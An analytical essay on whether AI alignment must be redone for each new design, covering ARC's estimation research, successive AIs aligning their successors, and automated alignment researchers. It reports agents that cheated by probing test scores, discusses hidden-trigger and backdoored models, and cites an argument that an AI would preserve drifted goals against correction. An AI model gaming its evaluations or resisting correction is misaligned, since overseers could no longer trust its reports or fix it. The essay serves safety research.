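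A company could keep the same rules of debate when it switches to a new architecture, but it might need new tools to show that the training had worked. If building those tools took new research each time, debate would still leave research to do for every new architecture. Much less would be needed if one method could explain any network, and the Alignment Research Center is trying to find such a method.

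## Explaining a network while it is being trained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano has recently returned to lead, wants an algorithm that explains a neural network while it is being trained. ARC's central conjecture is the closest thing in the field to a formal statement that interstice's claim is false.

Suppose a company has a program that examines what an AI system did and reports whether it was catastrophic. The company could search for the situations where such reports are most likely and train the system to make them as rare as possible. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) points out two weaknesses in this plan. A smart enough system might fool the program. Even with a perfect program, the company would have to estimate how often catastrophes happen, which is very slow if it has to wait for one to occur. The center has worked mostly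 on the second problem.

Very rare failures matter because they can become common when circumstances change. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of a model that checks with every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves badly only once it is (Hilton 2025, in *Low probability estimation*). Testers could put later dates on some newspaper articles, but a clever model would notice other details that didn't fit, such as the name of the president. Filling in those details at random might produce a few convincing sets of articles, but testers would need a way to estimate the probability of bad behaviour without first finding one.

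### Beating random sampling

In ARC's simplest example, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. Running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single catastrophe. But suppose we know from the structure of the network that the conditions are independent. We can then estimate each probability separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply them:

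10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

This takes about 3 × 10⁶ runs, or roughly 300 billion times fewer.

The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A useful explanation of a network therefore has to include any connections between its parts that affect the answer.

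ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, but another algorithm could use it to calculate probabilities. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have moved away from complete explanations, had been looking for explanations that people could understand.

### The matching sampling principle

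ARC conjectures that an algorithm with a good explanation of a network can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. A network with architecture *M* and weights *θ* takes a random input *x* and a second input *c*, called the context, and produces a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If we fix the context, run the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is *ε*² times the variance of the output. For example, an *ε* of 0.01 means 10,000 runs.

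The matching sampling principle has three layers:

- For every architecture *M*, there is an estimator *G*.
- For every set of weights *θ*, there is an explanation *π* at most a constant multiple of the length of *θ*.
- For every *ε*, the estimator takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/*ε*² runs, works "mechanistically", and satisfies

E_c[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² × E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))]

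In words, the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than sampling's. An earlier version had no contexts, so an "explanation" could have stated the right answer. With enough possible contexts, the explanation doesn't have room to list all the answers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must work from the structure of a computation and never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of a thousand tested numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator might instead start from a reason to expect half and treat different numbers as unrelated. It would then add only the 20 extra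 cases to half of the roughly one billion numbers, and estimate 50.000002 per cent.

The second method depends on two assumptions, that the split is even and that different numbers are uncorrelated. Mathematicians had already proved the first. Winer wrote that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November 2026. (Strictly, the hypothesis implies that any surplus stays about as small as it would with coin tosses, which is enough for this estimate.)

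### Why there should always be an explanation

A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if it misses some structure. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, a name Christiano takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that when a computation does something that would be very unlikely under a simple analysis, there is a reason, and adding that reason to the analysis corrects the estimate.

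For example, a circuit might output 1 only if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. With random inputs, each pair has a one in four chance of both being 1, so an analysis that treats the pairs as independent gives the circuit a 1/16 chance of outputting 1. The correct answer is 1/8, because both pairs contain *x*₂. A short note about the shared input is enough to fix the mistake.

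Some surprises are due to chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 49 per cent of cases instead of the expected 50. It might depend on only the first ten bits, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations might happen to give a 1. The explanation then only has to list the bits that matter, and the estimator can check all the combinations. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference.

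In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprise of this sort, and he thinks the principle is very likely true of neural networks too. This extrapolates from much simpler cases. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 also found a difficult case for the principle in mathematics, the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple reason why it should be.

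### Training the explanation alongside the network

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". Under this version, there is still an estimator for every architecture, and for every training algorithm *T* there is also an explaining algorithm *E* that takes at most a constant multiple of *T*'s time. *E* has access to the same random choices as *T*, so it can follow each step of training and update the explanation as the weights change. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over training runs.

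If *E* takes as long as *T*, the cost of training doubles. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100 per cent, "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". Christiano's standard in 2016 was an added cost of about 1 per cent. A permanent tax of 100 per cent would follow curve (c) of the earlier example, so interstice could still be right about the tax even if ARC's conjecture were true. But the money would go on computing, and developers would not need a new discovery for each new design.

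The conjecture limits how long an explaining algorithm runs, but not how much research people need to find one. The estimator can also differ from one architecture to the next, and the explaining algorithm from one training algorithm to the next, so a method could exist for every case without any single method working for all of them. Winer says that ARC still learns "new and important lessons" from each new architecture, and suggests that one academic work on transformers while others work on other kinds of computation. ARC's current work is therefore closer to a scheme for developing methods than to a single method.

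One possible route to a single estimator is to build one for a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program. ARC's principle covers a version of this machine that stops after a million steps. The estimator would also work for other architectures, because one can rewrite a network as a program for the machine. ARC thinks that solving the problem for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and can carry out any computation, might be major progress towards such an estimator. It expects these networks to be much harder than the ones it has studied so far.

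### What ARC can do so far

ARC's main result concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network from its weights, without running it. The weights are random, as they are before training starts, and the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

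Suppose a unit multiplies two such inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unit then replaces negative values with zero, as ReLU does, we can calculate from the weights alone that its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

Later layers are harder because the units feeding into them no longer follow bell curves and are correlated with each other. The algorithm therefore passes summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Including another order improves the estimate in a wide enough network but takes more computation.

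For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs on the order of *n*/*ε*² steps to reach a squared error of about *ε*², where *n* is the number of units per layer. Sampling needs on the order of *n*²/*ε*². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough *ε*, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

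The method did even better on rare events. For a network with four hidden layers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent, using as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with the same amount of computing would usually find no cases.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which ARC attributes to code that hasn't been seriously optimised. Depth is a more fundamental problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* is the highest order of cumulant, and their measurements roughly agree. With third-order cumulants, doubling the number of layers would make the squared error about eight times larger, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

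The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's methods "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers. The next round has opened (AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*), and the blogger jamesrahenry describes the contest's networks as 32 layers deep (*predicting a network without running*). ARC is very confident that better methods exist, but contestants may also use sampling, so the results could show that ARC is wrong.

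### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is explaining a random network, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step is updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

The current method works on random networks because low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important too. There are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the explanation would have to identify the ones that matter. By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

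Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

ARC has had much less success with networks that have already learned a task. Hilton describes experiments on small language models, with one to four layers, that estimated the probability of a rare event: the model's top prediction being some arbitrary word, such as "tree". A method based on the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for having favoured them. Christiano has since said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. AlgZoo, the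 collection of networks ARC practises on, includes one with only 432 parameters, trained to find the second-largest number in a list.

Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without examples of human play, so a short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed could in principle reproduce all its weights. But running that program would mean repeating the entire training, so a useful explanation would also need longer programs that run faster.

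### Why ARC has to watch the training

Some finished networks may be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled, through what is called indistinguishability obfuscation, so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless.

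Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such networks, but ARC wants a method that would work even in the worst case. It proposes to record each piece of structure as training adds it, before anything could hide it. If a model learned a fact of chemistry unknown to people and planned to misuse it, the explanation would also contain that fact, and the estimated risk of catastrophe should rise.

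Developers therefore couldn't count on the method for a model they had downloaded, or for one they had trained before the explaining algorithm existed. A company that keeps building on an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch. The AI in interstice's fable, which wants to convert its network to a sparser form, would have a similar problem. It could run an explaining algorithm during the conversion, but it might also need an explanation of its original weights, which somebody would have had to make while training it.

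### Facts that come from the world

The matching sampling principle assumes that inputs come from a known random process, but the inputs that matter most in practice come from people. We can't learn how often users ask for help with homework, for example, by analyzing a network's weights.

Winer proposes treating the network and its inputs differently. Training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas the inputs come from nature and haven't been optimised to fool anyone. ARC can therefore learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it analyses the network mechanistically. For instance, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, ARC can estimate that average from samples and then calculate what the network will do.

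The researcher who left in 2025 thought ARC was most likely to fail here. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American politics, so the explanation has to treat the pairing as a brute fact. But an algorithm that accepts brute facts might also accept "this model behaves well when people ask it to", which ARC needs to explain. An algorithm that tries to explain too much could use up its budget before it gets to the deception. For example, if a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both, the algorithm could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory.

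Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computational and to accept without explanation only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to state. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the algorithm would look for simpler facts that imply it. The algorithm also wouldn't have to decide which questions deserve attention, because it would record all the structure that training adds and leave random details to the estimator.

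This plan is much clearer, and in theory it deals with the objection about brute facts reasonably well. The difficulty is now explaining every computation in a network, as Christiano acknowledges, and ARC can't yet do that for a network with 432 parameters. The former researcher put the chance of the full plan working at about zero and reported that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 per cent.

The same critic worried about AI systems that hand their work to other AI systems. An explanation that assumes the second system will do as it is told can't show whether that system is cheating. Christiano agreed that an aligned AI might fail to align an AI that it builds, just as people might. He said ARC was working on how to align systems within the current paradigm and did not promise that all later systems would be aligned. His claim is much weaker than the phrase "for every architecture" in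 the conjecture suggests.

ARC also hasn't solved the weakness it put aside, which is that a system could fool the program looking for catastrophes. ARC hopes to detect when an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as the system tampering with a camera. Winer says that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work.

### Christiano's odds

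Besides the no-coincidence principle, ARC's plan assumes that finding an explanation for a behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training. Christiano considers this second assumption much riskier and gives it a less than even chance of being true. His evidence is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered. But they found both the patterns and the explanations by hand, and nobody knows whether patterns found by training on an enormous scale can be explained as readily.

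Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, and extending them to models trained on real-world data. He sees the work mainly as a backup for the 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down. He expects it to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If ARC's bets fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

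Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board and still leads ARC, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the page for an interview published in November. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving AI.

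## When each AI aligns its successor

If AI systems can do alignment research, people may have to align only one generation of them. That generation would find methods for aligning the next, which would do the same for its successor. An essay quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* suggests that this could go on indefinitely, "even to very high levels of capability".

This reply is compatible with nearly all of interstice's argument. Each new design might still need a new method, but AI systems would invent the methods, perhaps with so little effort that nobody would mind needing a new one each time. This works only if every generation successfully aligns the next and the systems are good enough at alignment research.

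### A small chance of failure, many times over

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* predicts that an AI with plans for the far future will be redesigned and copied many times. Even a tiny chance of failure each time adds up.

The table gives the chance that a chain of successors never fails. In the first case, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, as in interstice's example. In the other two, the chance of failure at step *n* shrinks as *n* grows, because the systems get better at alignment.

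| Steps | Always 0.01 | 0.01/*n* | 0.01/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 93% | 98.4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 87% | 98.4% |

With 0.01/*n*², the chain has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. In general, let *p*ₙ be the chance of failure at step *n* if all earlier steps succeeded, and suppose that failure is never certain. Then

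(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… > 0 exactly when *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

If the chance of failure at step *n* is 0.01/*n*², the chances add up to about 0.016 over infinitely many steps. If it is 0.01/*n*, the sum is infinite and the chain is certain to fail eventually, even though each step is safer than the last. But it would take about 10³⁰ steps for failure to become more likely than not. If redesigning stops being worthwhile after 1,000 rounds, the infinite sum hardly matters. A constant failure chance of one in 9,500 per round would then give the whole chain a 90 per cent chance of success.

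Making each step safer than the last need not take many more resources. Suppose that every extra check on a successor catches half of the failures that the other checks miss. Reducing the chance of failure at step *n* from 0.01 to 0.01/*n*² then takes about 20 extra checks at step 1,000 and about 40 at step 1,000,000. If designs also take more resources to develop over time, the share of resources used for checking falls towards zero.

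This assumes that the checks fail independently. If one design in 10,000 has a fault that none of the checks can detect, adding checks cannot lower the chance of failure at each step below one in 10,000, and the chain has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

The result also depends on what the 1 per cent represents. If it is doubt about a single method that will work either on every design or on none, the chain has a 99 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The pessimistic figures apply if each new design brings a separate risk, which is close to what interstice is trying to show. So the arithmetic shows how bad things get if designs keep bringing new risks, but it gives little reason to think they will.

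### Repairing failures

These figures assume that every failure is permanent. Suppose instead that an overseer finds and repairs nine failures in ten. The chance of a lasting failure falls to 0.1 per cent per step, and the chain can be about ten times as long for the same overall risk. If no failure is permanent, the share of aligned generations can stay high however long the chain gets. For example, if 1 per cent of aligned generations produce a misaligned one, and half of misaligned generations produce an aligned one, that share settles at about 98 per cent.

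Each generation of AI oversees the next. If an overseer's own goals have drifted and it passes them on faithfully, then by its standards nothing has gone wrong. Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI that ended up with different goals after improving itself would not want to change back, because it would want to preserve its new goals. Small changes are a particular problem because a system that compares its successor only with itself won't notice how far both have moved from the original.

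*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how people might take part in such a chain. Human researchers and many copies of "Agent N" study how to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, Agent N+1 goes to work, and one of its jobs is to help assess Agent N+2. Agent N+1 therefore has to be harmless, and people have to be able to check its research well enough to trust what it reports about Agent N+2.

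Bowkis and colleagues doubt that correcting mistakes would work as well in AI alignment as in other sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and later experiments corrected them. But a wrong belief about an AI's safety could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

People could keep a trusted early generation as a permanent overseer. Its goals would stay the same, but each new generation would be further ahead of it in ability. In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight generally got worse as that gap grew.

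### What error correction can preserve

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) makes the best case for a very long chain. They assume people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goal faithfully for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

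Part of the argument is that computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next inspection. If the institution keeps three copies of each bit and uses the majority value, the chance of an error is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven copies it is less than one in a billion. Computation can be nearly as reliable. If the institution repeats each part of a calculation on different hardware and uses the most common result, it can keep the overall chance of error the same however large the calculation gets. A calculation of *w* operations then takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations.

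This deals with much of interstice's worry about copies. An AI that sends a billion exact copies of itself into space can make sure they start out identical. The errors also have to be independent. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies in many different places.

In an exchange on the page *The Control Problem*, one participant imagines that an aligned AI could design a second one, with enough error-correcting code to keep it aligned until the heat death of the universe. The other replies that this attributes "a magical quality" to error correction. Finnveden and colleagues themselves say that error correction guarantees only correct storage and execution. An AI that works in the real world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals even if every bit is stored correctly.

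Error correction helps even less with a redesign. When the AI in interstice's fable converts itself to a sparser network, it changes its weights on purpose. A bit-by-bit comparison with the old weights would show many differences, but not whether any of them affects paperclips.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose other safeguards against drift. The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. When a researcher has to think about a topic for a long time, supervisors who spend much less time on it could approve each new idea. A majority vote would remove random drift, but not drift that affects every copy in the same way, such as when they all find the same bad argument convincing. The institution could also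 forbid a line of thought that kept causing trouble and, in the extreme case, halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

These safeguards work best for systems that change little, but Finnveden and colleagues also consider an AI that wants to replace itself with a new design. They suggest first testing the new system in many simulated situations. Testers who are at least as clever as the new system can usually anticipate how it might see through a test. If the new system is cleverer than its testers, Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the difference small and having several testers with more computing power examine each of its decisions.

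Testers cannot stage some situations. For example, a system could plan to misbehave only when shown the factors of a particular enormous number. It could easily recognise the factors, but the testers have no practical way to find them. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervision, or tools that let the testers see what the system is thinking. They estimate very roughly that for an AGI to analyse every part of a network as large as itself, it would need between 1 per cent and 10,000 per cent of the compute used to train the network. This extra compute is the alignment tax.

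They also consider an easier alignment problem than most people do. Human-level AI is enough for their purposes, so nobody has to align anything much smarter. Their institution dominates the world, so it can use very slow methods and never has to build a successor it doesn't trust. Given all this, they think it more likely than not that the institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. That seems reasonable for an institution that can refuse to change, but someone who hopes that each AI will align a more capable one, again and again, needs a much stronger claim.

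### AI systems that might hold back

An AI that cares about its goals may prefer not to improve itself if its successor might have different goals. Salib argues that this weakens a standard assumption in discussions of AI risk, that any capable AI with goals will try to improve itself. The AI could try to improve itself and stop just before its goals began to drift, but Salib doubts that it could tell when to stop unless it could already read the relevant parts of its own network.

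On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said that runaway self-improvement is less of a danger if AI systems can understand its risks before they can attempt it. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* (2023) leaves open when AI systems will start to care about the problem. They might start as soon as they have some awareness of their own situation, or only once they are far more capable than people and notice their goals drifting.

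*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI that finds its own network too messy to edit might instead work out how to build an AI that is much easier to understand. It would then have to extract its goals from the messy network only once, although even an AI with a clean design could run into the Löbian obstacle when building its own successors.

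Caution alone may not stop an AI from risking a misaligned successor. Suppose an AI expects an aligned successor to achieve three times as much as it could itself, and a misaligned one to achieve nothing. It does better on average by building the successor if the chance of alignment is above one in three. It would hold back only if the gain were smaller, if a misaligned successor would do serious damage, or if it could get most of the benefit more safely, such as by running the same program on faster chips.

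Carlsmith draws a more hopeful conclusion in an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research. An AI that escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, so any AI capable of escaping could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Somebody would therefore probably have an AI able to do this research before an AI took control. But that AI won't necessarily use its ability to solve alignment for people.

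### What automated researchers have done so far

Experiments in 2026 showed that AI agents can already do some kinds of alignment research very well. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

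(result − weak model's result) / (best result − weak model's result)

The "best result" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

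The agents' methods carried over less reliably than that score suggests. The agents had developed them for judging which of two chat answers people preferred. Their best method also worked for judging mathematics and computer code. Another worked for mathematics but failed for code, because it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much worse for code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they could have adapted it better, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with, which is the weakness interstice expects alignment methods to have.

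The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and they found new loopholes when the researchers closed old ones. Some worked out the right answers by changing their answer to one test question at a time and watching the score. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so they didn't need the weak model.

In April, Import AI (2026) commented that the real question was when machines would propose their own research directions, since this was the only meaningful part people had played. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents did much better when each started from a different direction. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a human researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves, and found no real difference.

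Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and falling for malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark, a method was measured by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Its score was the geometric average of these results, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

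The agents made progress on all ten failures, but the amount varied widely. Their best methods closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 per cent for deception and only 26 per cent for sycophancy. For every failure, the best method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Like the method for deception, selected methods for the other nine failures carried over to larger models. The largest jump in size was 4.7 times, for power seeking. In four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family, which makes this slightly better evidence than Canale's comparisons within one family. But all the models were language models, so this is weak evidence about a change as large as the ones Byrnes expects.

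For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote up ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the people, because the agents could see their scores and try again about 150 times, while each human idea got a single attempt. But being able to retry that often is a real and inexpensive advantage. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, excluding the computing for the experiments.

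One of the experiments comes close to an AI aligning its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's full alignment training.

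This is an impressive result for so little data, and it suggests that fixing known problems could eventually take very little effort. The two models were close in ability, though, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 also didn't have to invent a new kind of training, because the researchers let it change only the data. People had already decided which failures to look for and how to measure them.

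Chen and colleagues expect this sort of work to slow down. Their agents could try so many ideas because each attempt took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. If each attempt took three days, 150 attempts would need 450 days of machine time instead of about three. Capabilities research often gets feedback faster, so alignment could fall behind even while improving.

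*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has a more modest title than its first version, which included the word "reliably".

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith's essay helps show how widely these results apply. He sorts research by how people can judge its quality. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Most science is harder to judge, because people have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but the experiments eventually show who was right. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can judge work only by thinking and arguing about it. Their record there is fairly poor, and disagreements can last for centuries.

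The agents in both studies were trying to improve a number. Carlsmith thinks people can also automate much of the experimental work in alignment, because it resembles ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual work, such as describing a danger that no model yet poses, or combining many pieces of evidence into a judgement that a system is safe. A new design is likely to need this kind of work, because nobody has benchmarks for failures that have never occurred.

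Under his plan, people would first automate experimental research, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research, for instance by testing many forms of debate. The aim is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach this point without major conceptual advances. If those advances required a lot of help from AI, the plan would be circular, because people would need the AI researcher in order to build it.

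Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom worked on the debate research at UK AISI, are more doubtful. They argue that an AI's mistakes may be harder to find than a person's even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones those judges miss. Some would also be mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model being tested what the test is for.

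Their other main concern is that the pieces of evidence won't be independent. Suppose ten papers find a new system safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all ten are worthless without it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 per cent. Papers by copies of the same AI are likely to have a lot in common. Debate doesn't yet solve this, because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

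Mistakes that an AI shares with the generation before it keep the chance of failure at each step above some minimum, as a fault that no check can detect would. For the chain to last a very long time, each generation would have to find these shared mistakes, and people don't know how to train an AI to do that.

Some critics think the plan fails before it gets that far. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that aligning a superhuman AI takes a lot of difficult thinking, and that any AI that could do it quickly would itself be superhuman. Building that AI safely would then be as hard as the original problem. One commenter replied that a single step can be much easier than the whole problem. An AI that only proves theorems could settle important mathematical questions in alignment without being dangerous, and reviewing research usually takes less time than doing it. That seems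 right for problems people can state exactly, but the critic answered that the hardest part is deciding which problems to state.

The plan also depends on alignment research, and nobody knows how much is needed. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited work at the level of the best human experts might not be enough, and Hänni doubts that AI systems could ever finish solving alignment. Attempting a problem of unknown difficulty can be safe in mathematics, because a failed proof does no harm and Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Two companies' AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though nobody knew beforehand how hard that would be. With alignment, an AI may wrongly report that it has aligned its successor, and people might find out only once the successor is in use.

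## What follows if alignment is a recurring expense

A developer without competitors could take years to check each successor before using it, but one with competitors falls behind while it checks. It falls further behind if it has to do this for every new design instead of just once.

Suppose two rivals start with equal capacity, meaning everything they can do with their computers and AI systems. The reckless rival's capacity doubles every year. The careful rival spends the first year solving alignment permanently and doesn't grow, but its capacity doubles every year after that. After *t* years, the reckless rival's capacity has grown by a factor of 2^*t* and the careful rival's by 2^(*t*−1), so the careful rival's capacity remains half the reckless rival's.

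Now suppose that no such solution exists, and that alignment work lowers the careful rival's growth rate by 10 per cent every year. It manages 0.9 doublings a year instead of one, and after *t* years it is behind by a factor of

2^*t* / 2^(0.9*t*) = 2^(0.1*t*)

| Years | Factor behind after a single one-year delay | Factor behind with a 10 per cent lower growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.07 |
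| 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 32 |
| 100 | 2 | 1,024 |

For the first ten years, slower growth sets the careful rival back less than the delay does. After a century, slower growth leaves it with less than a thousandth of the other rival's capacity. The careful rival still has about 260,000 times its starting capacity after 20 years, so falling behind is a problem only if its goals depend on how it compares with the other, as they would in a war or a race to settle space.

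Alignment can also reduce the performance of every new system without slowing growth. If aligned systems always ran 10 per cent slower than unaligned ones, but their developer invested as much in the next system as before, they would stay 10 per cent behind. The gap widens only when alignment uses resources that would otherwise have gone into growth. In the simplest case, a company reinvests everything and grows in proportion to what it invests, so spending a tenth of its resources on alignment lowers its growth rate by a tenth.

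### The careful AI and its rivals

interstice's fable about the paperclip-maker goes on to describe a race. In *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, the AI has found the best possible way to align its successor, which is to run it in simulated environments and examine its thoughts with custom interpretability tools. This takes two days. While a copy of the AI supervises the process, a program that monitors network traffic detects another AI on the loose.

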